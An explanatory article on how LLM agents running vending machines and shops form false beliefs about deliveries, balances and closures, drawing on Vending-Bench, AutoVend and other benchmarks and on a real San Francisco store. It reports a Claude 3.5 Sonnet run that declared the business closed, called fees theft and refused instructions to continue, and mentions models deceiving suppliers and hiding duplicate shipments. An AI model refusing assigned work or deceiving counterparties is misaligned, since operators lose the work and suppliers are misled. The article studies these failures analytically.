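# False beliefs about business state in long-running AI agents: deliveries that had not arrived and closures that had not happened

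## How an agent that runs a business learns what state the business is in

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that uses software tools to work on a task over many steps. Since early 2025, researchers and companies have put such agents in charge of small businesses, including a vending machine, a supermarket and an office shop. Most of these businesses were simulated, and a few were real. The agent orders stock, sets prices, answers email and has to cover the running costs. It also has to keep track of the state of the business, and some agents have made serious mistakes about it. They have tried to stock a machine with goods that were still in transit, or declared a business closed while its account was still being charged a daily fee.

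The business state is the set of facts that are true of the shop or simulator at a given moment, including stock on hand, orders in transit, cash, fees due, and whether the business is open or closed. A human shopkeeper picks up much of this without trying by walking past the shelves. An agent gets this information only from tool calls and incoming messages.

### The agent loop

The language model in an agent only produces text, and ordinary software does the rest. At each step, the software gives the model a stretch of recent text, called the context window, which holds the task instructions, the model's earlier messages and the results of its earlier tool calls. The model's output is usually a request to run a tool, such as one that reads the inbox or looks up the stock in storage. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The programmer Simon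 Willison, writing about agents that produce code, summarises the design as "LLM + system prompt + tools in a loop", where the system prompt is the standing instructions. Andon Labs built its vending simulation on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, in which the core of an agent takes only a few lines of code. The institute's example calls the model, appends the reply to the list of messages, runs any tool calls in the reply, and repeats.

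The model gets information about the shop only as text in its context window. If no tool call checks the storage room and no message mentions it, any changes there since the last step are missing from that text.

The loop also continues when the model replies without calling a tool. In UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the default response to such a reply is a stock message with instructions to proceed to the next step using its best judgement. The vending simulation sends a similar instruction to continue the mission by using its tools. An agent that announces the end of its business therefore receives the same instruction, and the simulation keeps running.

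### Vending-Bench

Many of the detailed traces of these errors come from Vending-Bench, a simulation that Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, released in February 2025. (A trace is the saved sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results.) The agent runs one vending machine. It starts with $500 and owes $2 a day for the machine's location. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders from them by email and waits for the goods to arrive in storage. The goods must then go into the machine before anyone can buy them. The main agent cannot move them, so it instructs a sub-agent, a second model with tools for physical jobs such as restocking, and relies on that model's report for some of what it knows about the business.

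Tool calls advance the simulated clock by 5 minutes to 5 hours, and one tool skips to the next day. Goods that were not in storage when the agent checked in the morning may be there by the afternoon, but the agent will not know unless it checks again or receives a message about them.

The agent's context window is deliberately limited to 30,000 tokens (word fragments, so roughly 20,000 English words). A run can last up to 2,000 messages, and in a long run the early part drops out of the model's input well before the end. To make up for this, the agent has a scratchpad for notes and some simple databases where it can store supplier addresses, orders or prices and look them up later, but it is not required to use them. Andon Labs ran each model five times, and runs of the same model often ended very differently.

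The simulation ends early only if the fee goes unpaid for 10 consecutive days. Slow sales do not end it, and neither does an announcement by the agent that it has closed the business. An agent that never bought or sold anything could pay the fee out of its $500 for 250 days. An imagined shutdown, in which the agent takes a closure or failure as fact although the business is still running, can therefore happen at many points in a run.

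Andon Labs now lists this version as deprecated, and newer models run under the rules of its successor, *Vending-Bench 2*. The $500 and the $2 fee carry over, and the agent now goes bankrupt after missing payment for more than 10 consecutive days. A run lasts one simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Deliveries can be late, suppliers can go out of business, and the agent has better tools for notes and reminders. The instructions also specify when some information becomes available. Goods appear in the storage inventory automatically on arrival, but the email inbox refreshes overnight, so an inventory query can show a delivery hours before an email could. Card payments reach the account within a day, but cash stays in the machine until the agent has it collected, so the bank balance alone can understate what the business has earned.

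Scores under these rules are now far above the $500 starting balance. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finishes the year with $15,514.70 on average, and all of the top ten models average more than $7,000. But an agent can misjudge several deliveries in a year and still finish with a high balance, so the leaderboard doesn't show how often newer models act on false beliefs about the business.

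Real shops work in much the same way, except that people move the goods. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had by then installed seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent firms, and its staff may restock them for a fee when an agent asks. The rules differ from shop to shop. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in its San Francisco office and told the agent it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, with no ten-day grace period.

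### State, observation, record and belief

An agent can be wrong about whether a carton of drinks has arrived. Suppose it orders a carton of 24 cans on Monday. The supplier's confirmation email gives Thursday as the expected arrival date, and the van comes at two o'clock that Thursday afternoon.

At eight on Thursday morning, the true state is that the carton is in the van. The agent's observation is the information it has received about that state, which here is only Monday's email. Its record is what the agent or its software has written down, perhaps a note that reads "24 cans, Thursday". Its belief shows in what it does next. If it sends the sub-agent to put 24 cans into the machine, it is treating the carton as received. The carton is then a phantom delivery, which is an order that the agent treats as received although it has not arrived.

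| Moment | True state | Latest observation | Record | Belief, as the next action shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 08:00, no inventory check yet | Carton in the van | Email with Thursday as expected date | "24 cans, Thursday" | Cans are in storage: agent orders a restock |
| Thursday 15:00, last check at 08:00 | 24 cans in storage | Inventory at 08:00: no cans | "Cans missing" | Cans are lost: agent demands a refund |
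| Thursday 16:00, after a fresh check | 24 cans in storage | Inventory: 24 cans | "42 cans" | There are 42 cans: agent plans a restock of 42 |
| Friday 09:00, after the restock | 24 cans in the machine, none in storage | Sub-agent's report: 24 cans stocked | "24 cans now in machine" | Cans are still in storage: agent orders the same restock |

The email in the first row is accurate, but the expected date it gives is a forecast and does not show whether the carton has arrived. On Thursday afternoon, the agent relies on an inventory result that was correct at eight o'clock but is now out of date. The figure of 42 cans is an error made in copying the observation into the record. On Friday, the observation and the record are both correct, but the agent acts against them.

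An agent has particular reason to doubt its own notes. Once the original inventory result has dropped out of the context window, the note with 42 cans may be all that is left of it, and rereading that note from the scratchpad gives the agent its own earlier mistake as a tool result. The simulator, however, updates the storage inventory whenever goods move, so a query to the inventory returns what is in storage at that moment.

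### Acting without seeing everything

Decision theorists have a standard description for tasks of this kind, the partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the one who acts never sees the whole state and has to choose on the strength of incomplete observations. "Markov" means that the current state, together with the action, fixes the odds of what comes next, so that the earlier history adds nothing once the current state is known. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, use this description for their own benchmark, in which a single agent operates 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days. Their state includes the date, cash, inventory, outstanding orders, the products and prices in each machine, and the hidden conditions of customer demand. An action is a tool call. One line of their notation covers what the agent gets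 to see:

Z(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

This is the probability of receiving the observation o at the next step, given the state s that holds by then and the action a that the agent has just taken. The formula includes the action because what the agent observes depends on what it does. It can query the warehouse to get a list of stock by product, but if it changes the price of cola, the result only confirms the price and doesn't show whether the carton has arrived. Two different states can also produce the same observation. An agent that has only Monday's email can't tell whether the carton is in the van or in storage until it checks.

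How much an agent has to check depends on what information it receives automatically. In AutoVend, due orders arrive at the start of each day, before the agent gets a daily report listing goods in transit, arrivals by day and any delayed orders. This sequence avoids a problem in Vending-Bench, where goods can arrive after the agent's first check of the morning. However, the AutoVend report gives warehouse stock only as a total, which could be thousands of units even if there is no cola, so the agent has to query for the number of units of each product. Shi and colleagues provide no tool that returns the demand parameters or the sales lost to empty shelves. An agent that is wrong about its stock could have checked it, but it may have had no way to find out that it was wrong about demand.

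### What "belief" means here

In the theory of these decision processes, a belief assigns a probability to every possible state, and each new observation shifts the probabilities. An ideal agent at eight on Thursday might hold a 70% belief that the carton was still in the van, and would see that an inventory check was worth the few minutes it takes. The loop around a language model keeps no such table, and a trace contains only messages, tool calls and tool results. In this subject, "belief" therefore means what the agent treats as true in its statements and actions. The word implies nothing about inner experience or about what the model's internal computations represent.

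An agent's statements are not always good evidence of what it believes. An agent can write that a delivery has arrived and then check the inventory, which suggests it is less sure than it sounded. It can also lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports runs of three new models from September 2026 in which all three deceived suppliers. xAI's Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. If such an agent emails a supplier to deny receiving a carton, the email is poor evidence that the agent believes the carton is missing. Its restocking orders and private notes are better evidence, because it has no supplier to mislead there.

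### Three explanations for a false belief

Several kinds of error can lead an agent to try to restock from a delivery that has not arrived, and they need different fixes. For example, better memory will not help an agent that never checked whether the delivery had arrived.

The agent may have lost track of the state of the business. In a state-tracking error, the agent receives correct information and later acts in a way that contradicts it. For example, the inventory tool returns zero cans at 08:00, and at 08:10 the agent sends the sub-agent to fetch 24 cans. To identify this kind of error, a reader of the trace checks whether the correct information reached the agent before it acted.

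If the agent had only Monday's email to go on, the explanation depends on whether it could have checked. If one inventory query would have answered the question and the agent went ahead on a guess, the explanation is an unverified assumption. If no check existed, the agent had no way to know, and neither explanation applies.

A fabricated result is a tool output, message or completed action that the agent reports but that does not appear in its log. For example, if the agent writes that the supplier has confirmed delivery, but no such email reached the inbox, the agent invented the confirmation. If the main agent repeats a false report from the sub-agent, it has not fabricated a result, because it did receive that report and any fabrication happened earlier.

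These tests can be hard to apply because "reached the agent" can mean that the information appeared somewhere in the trace, or that it was still in the context window when the agent made the mistake. In a run with a 30,000-token window, information can drop out weeks of simulated time before the mistake. If an agent contradicts an inventory result that has dropped out, that is still a state-tracking error under the definition above. But an agent that acts against a result still in its window has a different problem from one that has lost the result and kept no note.

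A single episode can involve more than one explanation. For example, at 08:00 the agent assumes that the carton has arrived because the delivery date has come, and it orders a restock. The sub-agent reports that storage holds no cans. The agent repeats the order with that report still in view, which is a state-tracking error, and then notes on its scratchpad that the supplier has emailed proof of delivery, although the supplier has sent no such email. Each of these three acts needs its own label, because a single label for the whole run would hide two of them. If the agent rereads its notes a week later, the log will contain the invented claim as the output of a memory tool, so anyone applying the test has to trace the claim back to the inbox where the email should have been.

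## Ordered goods treated as delivered

In the carton example, the agent orders a restock on Thursday morning while the cans are still in the van. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the paper that introduced Andon Labs' simulation, reports that agents made this mistake in several runs. Typically, an agent had an email with an expected arrival date. When the date came, it acted as though the goods were in storage and took the resulting error as a sign that something had gone badly wrong.

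### The error hour by hour

To order goods in Vending-Bench, the agent must email a wholesaler the product names and quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. It then receives a confirmation email with an expected arrival date. The goods arrive a few days after the order, and the agent gets another email once they are in storage. Each morning it is also notified of the previous sales and any new email.

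The timetable below applies this to the carton. The clock times are illustrative, but the events follow the order that Backlund and Petersson describe.

| Time | In the simulator | What the agent has to go on | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | Supplier accepts an order for 24 cans | Confirmation email with Thursday as expected date | Turns to other work |
| Thursday 08:00 | Cans in the van, none in storage | Morning notice with no email about an arrival | Treats the date as proof of arrival |
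| Thursday 08:05 | No change | The same | Tells the sub-agent to put 24 cans in the machine |
| Thursday 08:30 | Sub-agent finds no cans in storage | Sub-agent's report of missing items | Starts looking for someone to fix the problem |
| Thursday 14:00 | Van arrives, 24 cans in storage | Nothing new until it checks the inventory or its email | Keeps chasing the missing order |
| Friday 08:00 | 24 cans in storage | Notice of new email, including the one about the arrival | Can restock, if it reads the email |

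The agent believes the cans are in storage. Within half an hour, the sub-agent reports that they are missing but doesn't explain why. The van may be late, the parcel may be lost, or the supplier may never have sent anything. In the failing runs, the agents concluded that something had gone seriously wrong and looked for a remedy. That conclusion did more damage than the original mistake because it can persist after the van arrives, until the agent checks the inventory or reads the new email.

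The expected date may have been a reasonable guide to the day of delivery, but it didn't establish the hour. Waiting would soon resolve the problem. Two tool calls, one taking five simulated hours and the other 75 minutes, would move the clock from 08:30 to 14:45, when an inventory query would list 24 cans. Skipping to Friday would cost $2 in fees and a day's sales. Backlund and Petersson note that a human could recover by waiting for the arrival email or checking the inventory again later.

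### Three runs that went wrong

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score in the original test, but its shortest run lasted only about 18 simulated days. The agent believed its orders had arrived when they were still on the way, told the sub-agent to stock the machine, and got errors back.

The agent also wrongly assumed that the business would fail after 10 days without sales. A run ends only after 10 consecutive days of unpaid fees, so a late delivery makes the business lose some sales but does little other harm. Under the agent's mistaken rule, every day with an empty machine brought failure closer, and the agent couldn't sell anything until it had worked out how to fill the machine.

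The published excerpts pick up at message 190 of 1,076, when the agent searched the web for emergency contacts, including a chief executive. Three messages later it emailed an "Executive Team" to warn of a critical system failure and the immediate collapse of the business. It looked for a vending machine support team, which does not exist in the simulation. At message 245 it sent a closure notice on the grounds that less than 24 hours remained before the business met the conditions for failure. From then on it treated the business as closed, although the simulator kept charging the daily fee.

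The agent was in no danger of bankruptcy at this point. According to a later message in the trace, it had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

The $476 balance equals the opening $500 less twelve daily fees, so it reflects no payment for goods. The supplier may not have charged the account yet, the order email may have lacked something the supplier needed, or the agent may have got its balance wrong. The published excerpts do not show whether the supplier ever charged for the order. Waiting for the goods is a remedy only if they are on the way. Backlund and Petersson write that the agent believed its orders had arrived "before they actually have", which implies that a delivery was coming, but a reader can't confirm this from the excerpts.

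In its worst-scoring run, OpenAI's o3-mini also assumed that items had arrived while they were still in transit, and then tried hard to find someone who could resolve the issue. Later in the run it wrote its tool calls as plain text, a separate failure that left it unable to act.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also treated undelivered orders as delivered, and it gave up. By message 1,729 of 2,000, it wrote that it was down to its last few dollars and that the business was close to collapse. It still had roughly $250, about half its starting balance, which it could have checked with one query.

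None of the excerpts from these three runs includes the mistaken restocking order. Sonnet's excerpts begin after the errors, o3-mini's show the broken tool calls, and the single message from Gemini is about money. Readers have to rely on Backlund and Petersson's account of the full traces for the delivery mistake. They call it the usual way for the models to fail but don't say how many runs it happened in, so readers can't calculate a rate.

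The results below are the paper's scores for the three models, each run five times under the original rules. All three models were available in February 2025.

| Operator | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold | Mean days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 0 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 0 | 86 |
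| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 0 | 35 |
| Human, one run | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 344 | 67 |

All three models finished above the $500 starting balance on average, but each had at least one run without a sale. An agent that wrongly believes a delivery has arrived can have such a run, because the machine stays empty if the agent never gets the goods into it. An agent that never manages to place an order will also sell nothing, as Backlund and Petersson saw with some of the weaker models. The human result is a single run by one person, so it doesn't show how often people would make such mistakes.

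An agent can score well while confused about its stock. In Sonnet's most successful run, the agent tracked sales carefully and worked out that it sold more at weekends. But when the machine ran low, it ordered new goods instead of restocking it from storage, and the stock in storage kept growing. This is nearly the reverse of a phantom delivery, since the goods had arrived and the agent ordered as if they had not. Net worth counts unsold goods at their wholesale price, so the surplus hardly affected the score.

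In another Sonnet run, the second shortest, the agent had not understood how to stock the machine and wrongly blamed the poor sales on the location. It then looked into permits for a new site, tried to get a tax number and set up meetings with vendors about other locations.

### Newer models in AutoVend

AutoVend tests much newer models, although its shop works differently. Shi and colleagues start each agent with 40,000 yuan, an empty warehouse and a catalogue of 1,372 products. The 20 machines stand in factories, campuses, housing, commercial venues and offices, and each holds up to 200 units. The agent pays when it places an order, and the goods reach the warehouse three days later. According to its instructions, a delivery may come earlier or later than the three days the supplier promises.

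Goods in the warehouse can't be sold until someone visits the machine and puts them on its shelves, at a charge of 35 yuan per machine per day. The agent requests this through a restocking tool, without a sub-agent. The tool checks each requested item against the warehouse stock and the space in the machine, carries out the valid requests, and returns a reason for each one it rejects. A rejected request moves no stock and triggers no visit charge. An agent that tries to restock from an undelivered order therefore gets a specific error from the simulator itself.

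The score is the agent's net assets on the last day:

NA = B + Σₖ cₖhₖ

Here B is cash, cₖ is the unit cost of product k, and hₖ is the number of unexpired units of that product on shelves, in the warehouse or in transit. Because a unit in transit counts as much as one in the warehouse, a mistaken belief about where the goods are costs money only when it leads to lost sales, extra storage rent or expired goods.

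Shi and colleagues compared five models with a rule-based program. The program sets a stock target for each product from the last 30 days of demand, weighing lost sales against storage and spoilage. When it orders, it accounts for delivery time, available stock and outstanding orders. It uses only information that the agents could get. Each model ran three times in the same simulated world with the same random seed.

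| Operator | Mean net assets, thousand yuan | Standard deviation | Mean tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.35 | 34.09 | 3,950 |
| Rule-based program | 210.97 | n/a | 1,624 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.43 | 16.70 | 670 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.92 | 27.20 | 2,118 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.04 | 11.33 | 1,013 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.52 | 41.75 | 517 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three of its runs. The other four models did not beat it in any of their 12 runs. All 15 runs still ended with more than the initial 40,000 yuan, so the businesses were profitable. None resembled the Vending-Bench runs that ended without a sale.

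The clearest stock error comes from a run of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI. On day 170 the agent sent a batch of 49 restocking requests for seven sites. The simulator rejected all 49 because the warehouse didn't hold enough of the products requested. The agent had seen that the warehouse contained 4,701 units in total, and an order was in transit. After the rejections, the agent ended the day and waited for the delivery.

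This looks like a phantom delivery, but the published account doesn't confirm it. The agent may have treated the order in transit as received, or it may have seen a large total and assumed that it included the right products. Shi and colleagues lean towards the second reading, since they conclude that restocking plans need a check on each product. They do not report what the incoming order contained, or what the agent wrote about it before sending the batch.

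Kimi K3 then waited, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed to do in the Vending-Bench run. It would be a mistake to credit the newer model alone, because Kimi K3 had a daily report that listed goods in transit and received a stated reason for every rejection. Its machines were also already trading, whereas Sonnet was trying to fill its machine for the first time.

GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, made a smaller error and then repeated it. On day 163 the agent made four requests, each for four units of a product, when the warehouse held only three units. The simulator rejected all four requests, and the agent then sent the three units to one site. On day 168 it made the same four requests and fixed them in the same way. The agent used the error messages to fix its current plan but did not apply the correction to its next one.

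AutoVend agents can record such a correction in a notebook, which holds up to 6,000 characters and is kept when the software shortens the conversation history. Shi and colleagues do not report whether GLM-5.3-Flash had written anything about the shortage, so the repeat could have resulted from a missing note or from a note that the agent didn't use.

In another Kimi K3 run, the agent placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. Some of the products had no recorded sales in that period. The warehouse already held 2,158 unexpired units of one of them, and the agent ordered 80 more. At 0.03 yuan per unit per day, rent for the existing units cost about 65 yuan a day. The agent may have believed it was short of the product, or it may equally have reused an old shopping list without considering stock.

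Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3 also repeatedly left machines without stock while the warehouse held products for them. Claude Sonnet 5.5's machines were completely empty on about a quarter of site-days (one machine on one day), compared with under 2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Here too, the figures don't show whether the cause was a mistaken belief or a decision to save on visits.

Shi and colleagues picked their failure cases by inspecting trajectories, and they say the cases do not establish how common the behaviour is or what causes it. They published no such case for GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, but those models may also have made stock errors. The cases do show that models from 2026 can still plan a restock around goods the warehouse doesn't have.

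### Other simulated shops from 2026

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) comes closest to measuring how often agents act without checking. Its agent runs a supermarket with 96 products for up to 180 days. The simulator picks a random delivery time for each order, and goods arrive between one day and the next. They wait in a queue if storage is full, and stored goods are not on sale until the agent puts the product on display. An inventory tool lists the units on hand, the units waiting for space and the quantities still to be delivered.

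For each order or price change, the researchers recorded whether the agent had looked up all the relevant information earlier that day. For an order, this meant the inventory, recent sales, supplier prices and some sign of supplier quality, such as return rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made every required check before 96.9% of its actions, while xAI's Grok-4.3 had done so before none of its actions.

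These figures come only from the run in which each model's shop survived longest. They also do not isolate stock errors, because an agent that checks its inventory but not the return rates still fails the test. Grok-4.3's zero therefore doesn't mean that it never checked its stock. Zhang and colleagues report no individual trace in which an agent treats an undelivered order as received.

They did find that agents often ignored products that were selling fast or had run out. Depending on the model, agents had not reordered or repriced between 33% and 88% of these products that day or in the three days before. But shortages are weak evidence of a false belief, because even a reference program with access to hidden data, including supplier quality, had at least one product short on 122 of the 180 days, compared with 137 for GPT-5.5.

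*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates online stores where purchase orders arrive at 08:00, during the daily settlement before the agent's working day. As in AutoVend, this rules out a delivery later in the day. However, the agent's automatic messages cover only the news, the time, a low bank balance and its token use. To get anything more precise, it has to make a tool call, which takes simulated minutes.

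As with the Vending-Bench leaderboard, these errors can't be identified from scores alone. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) judges agents running a cross-border shop by their final profit, partly because delayed and connected consequences make individual decisions hard to assess. The best model did much worse than strategies designed by humans, but that gap could come from poor prices or badly chosen products as easily as from misjudged stock.

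Finding a phantom delivery requires comparing the agent's actions with the state of the shop at that moment. Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) have released ten sample runs from *StoreBench*, with their final ledgers and software that recomputes the scores, but they keep the simulator private to protect the test. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the shop to see what a stock query would have returned at a given point.

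An agent that holds no stock cannot be wrong about what is in its storage room, but it can still be wrong about other things, such as dates. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), agents run a drop-shipping store, which holds no stock because the supplier sends each item to the customer after the customer orders it. On day 282 of a 365-day run, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max recorded day 285 as the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty places in the store, although 83 days remained. It corrected the mistake only after day 285 had passed and the simulation was still running.

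## A business believed closed while its fees still ran

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet run that began with a late delivery continued for more than 800 messages after the agent sent its closure notice. During that time the agent wrote that the business was dead and that the daily fee was theft.

### From a misread rule to a refusal

The agent's first false belief about closure was that the business would fail after 10 days without sales. The actual rule was 10 days of unpaid fees. Because the agent had the number right, it probably garbled a rule it had received, although Backlund and Petersson do not print its instructions. An owner who never sells anything would fail on day 10 under the agent's version and on day 260 under the real one.

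The second false belief was that the business had closed. At message 245 the agent gave notice of an "impending closure". By message 311 it was stating that the business had closed on 15 February 2025. As evidence it cited its own actions, writing that it had ceased all operations, sent closure notices and asked for its funds back. None of these was confirmation from the simulator that the business had ended.

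No tool that Backlund and Petersson describe, for the main agent or its sub-agent, could have ended it.

After the notice, the agent found that the simulator had charged another $2. It believed the business had closed and could not explain the fee, so at message 311 it reported an unauthorized charge to "All Departments". At message 359 it reported the fee to the FBI as an automated financial crime, which followed fairly naturally from the same belief.

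The agent then stopped working. When the software sent its usual instruction to continue the mission, the agent answered at message 391 that there was no business to operate and that this was its final response. But it kept replying. One reply imitated an entry in a crime database, another declared the business physically non-existent, and a later one was a stage direction announcing complete silence. The last message, number 1,076, is empty. The 686 messages from the first refusal to the end make up nearly two-thirds of the run. Backlund and Petersson don't explain why the run ended before the 2,000-message limit, but a lack of money can't be the reason.

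The business was still open when the agent called it deceased in message 411, and the agent's own figures showed that it was not close to failing. The imitation database entry in that message listed $24 as stolen, $476 as under attack and $2 as the daily theft. The $476 was the remaining balance, enough to pay the $2 daily fee for 238 days.

The $24 doesn't quite fit the length of the run, since about 18 simulated days should have cost around $36. That would leave a balance of $464, enough for 232 days, so the conclusion is the same.

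The lowest final net worth among Sonnet's five runs was also $476. That figure probably comes from this run, which would mean the balance did not change after message 411. Only tool calls advance the simulator's clock, so the agent had probably stopped the fee by refusing to work, although the business was still open.

### Evidence that could only confirm the closure

The agent saw several signs that the business was still running or that its view of the problem was wrong. It interpreted each one to fit its account of a business that had failed and then been plundered.

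| Message | What the agent had to go on | What this indicated | How the agent described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 | No replies to its requests for help | It was writing to people who did not exist in the simulator | A critical system failure |
| 311 | A $2 fee after the closure notice | The business was still open | An unauthorized charge |
| 391 | An instruction to continue | There was still a business to run | A request to run something that no longer existed |
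| 411 | A balance of $476 | The business could pay its fees | Funds under attack |
| 411 | Further instructions to continue | The same as at message 391 | Attempts to interfere with a crime scene |

The silence at message 193 occurred because the simulator has no executive team or support department. It writes replies for wholesalers with real-world email addresses, but emails to executives or support go unanswered however the business is doing.

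The fee should have been the most useful of these observations, because the simulator charges it only while the business is running. But the agent took either outcome as consistent with closure. If the fee had stopped, that would have confirmed the closure, and when it continued, the agent concluded that someone was stealing. A simpler explanation, which required no thief or compromised system, was that the notice hadn't worked. The agent could have tested this by checking the storage room, having the sub-agent stock whatever had arrived, and waiting until the next morning for a sale, which would have been hard to explain as a crime.

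The ten-day rule went untested in a similar way. The run lasted about 18 days and the agent never managed to stock the machine, so the supposed deadline must have passed while the simulation was still running. An agent still waiting for the business to fail might have noticed, but this one had already announced the closure, so it learned nothing when the deadline passed.

Once the agent stopped using tools, it received no new information about the business. The instruction to continue was worded the same every time and had nothing in it about stock, sales or money. The only other new text in the agent's context window was its own previous refusals.

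Qwen3.7-Max, a newer model, handled a comparable but milder mistake better. It had recorded the wrong end date in MerchantBench, but eventually took the continuing simulation as evidence that its note was wrong.

Sonnet's later messages include a crime database entry and a proclamation about the laws of physics. These look like genre writing, and a language model that has produced pages of official-sounding alarm may simply continue in that style. If so, the wording is poor evidence of any settled view about the fee. Sonnet's conduct is better evidence, because it stopped running the machine and pursued the fee as a wrong done to it, as someone would who believed the business was closed.

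### Announcing a closure and bringing one about

Words can sometimes change the status of a thing. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin called such utterances performatives. For example, a person who says "I name this ship" at a launch names the ship by saying so.

Austin first requires an accepted procedure that gives the words their effect. The right person must then use it in the right circumstances and carry it out correctly and completely. When one of these conditions fails, the utterance misfires and the intended act does not take place. One of his examples is a husband who tells his wife "I divorce you" in a country that does not recognise divorce by those words. They remain married, even if he means it. Austin treated insincerity separately, because someone who promises insincerely has still made a promise.

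Sonnet's closure notice fails Austin's first condition. The simulator, as its makers describe it, has no way to close a business by email, so the notice had no effect, however formal it was or however many people received it.

The agent had some reason to expect its closure notice to work, because other emails in Vending-Bench do change the state of the business. For example, when the agent emails an order to a wholesaler, it is charged and the goods are delivered. An order fails if the agent forgets the account number, but the agent can fix that with a second email. It could not have fixed the closure notice that way, because Vending-Bench has no procedure for closing the business by email.

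Austin also pointed out that a misfire can have consequences. A bigamist doesn't succeed in marrying a second time, but he has still done something. Sonnet's closure notice stayed in the agent's history, and at message 311 the agent cited its own announcement, "Closure notices sent", as evidence that the business had ended.

A human owner could make the same mistake at first. Suppose the owner of a gift shop emails customers, staff and suppliers to say "we are closed", locks the door and goes home, but never ends the lease. The email is true in the sense that the shop has stopped trading, but the owner still has to pay next month's rent.

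Sonnet's position was similar up to this point. It correctly stated that operations had ceased, but wrongly inferred that its obligations had ceased too. The owner, however, can end the lease, for example by giving notice or agreeing an early end with the landlord. If he called the rent theft, the landlord could show him the lease. Sonnet wrote to departments that did not exist, and nobody in the simulation could correct it.

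The comparison doesn't show that people are immune to this error. An owner who had never rented a shop might well believe for a month that the email was enough. It would be much stranger if he still believed it after the landlord explained the lease, but Sonnet never received such an explanation. It had only the fee and an instruction to continue, and would have had to work out what they implied.

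### Gemini 1.5 Pro's missing money

Gemini 1.5 Pro made the simpler mistake of writing about its last few dollars when it still had roughly $250. That would have paid the fee for about 125 days, or bought about 128 cans of Red Bull at the $1.95 a can that Sonnet quoted in an order during another run.

The business may have owned more than that. Net worth includes unsold goods and cash still in the machine, and none of Gemini 1.5 Pro's five runs ended below $439.20. Unless this run made a good profit in its last 271 messages, it had roughly $190 in unsold goods or uncollected cash when the agent wrote that the business was on the verge of collapse.

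Unlike Sonnet, which had its balance right but was wrong about the status of the business, Gemini was wrong only about its balance. It knew it still had a machine to run, and in the same message it said it would continue to track stock and concentrate on selling large items. Austin's account doesn't apply here, because Gemini didn't try to change anything by announcing the balance.

Gemini's belief could still have damaged the business. An agent that thinks it has no money has a reason not to order stock, and a machine without stock earns nothing, so the business can decline much as the agent expects. Backlund and Petersson say Gemini gave up, although the message they print shows it continuing with a reduced plan. They don't say when it had last checked its balance.

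### Luna's closed days

In April 2026 Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco, did close for several days because its AI agent got the staff schedule wrong. Andon Labs had taken a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 into a bank account and given a debit card to the agent, Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shop opened on 10 April. Luna chose the stock, hired the staff, scheduled their shifts and gave them instructions over Slack. It could not open the door itself, so the shop could trade only when a person was there.

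Luna's first lapse was a scheduling mistake around the store's opening. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), relaying a Business Insider report, says Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day at the weekend, then got one of its new employees to come in at the last minute. de Boer's *An AI Bot Is Actually Running a Retail Store in San Francisco* places the missed shift on the second day, which fits a weekend better because the store opened on Friday 10 April. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes too few workers for the weekend peak, which may be the same incident.

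The second, more serious lapse was in staff scheduling. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a schedule so muddled that the shop had been closed for three days. Pena (2026) reported in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* that Luna had mistakenly scheduled no employees for three days.

Three days of rent come to about $750. Luna later estimated the shop's revenue at $6,000 to $8,000 a month, according to the news site Observer. At that rate, three days without sales would also cost the shop $600 to $800 in revenue. The shop had lost $13,000 by the time of the New York Times report, so the closure can account for only a small part of that loss.

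These reports are evidence that Luna failed to plan, but none includes a message from those days showing that it also believed the shop was open, such as an invitation to a customer or a request that an absent employee restock a shelf. They describe Luna forgetting or muddling shifts. On the opening weekend, it discovered the gap in time to find someone to work. It is less clear why it failed to do so over the three days. It may not have noticed that the shop was empty, in which case it probably did hold a false belief, or it may have noticed and found nobody free to work.

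Backlund told Pena that Luna wrote several messages about the episode, apparently including an apology for the schedule. The published quotation is hard to follow, but it suggests that Luna accepted what had happened once it knew.

Unlike Sonnet's notice, a staff schedule also has a procedure for putting it into effect. Employees come in when they are scheduled, so a day with no names on it can close the shop even if the agent never mentions a closure. Andon Labs staff also carry out Luna's other decisions. The company formally employs the workers, and bzh.life reports that its staff handle the pay when Luna cancels a shift.

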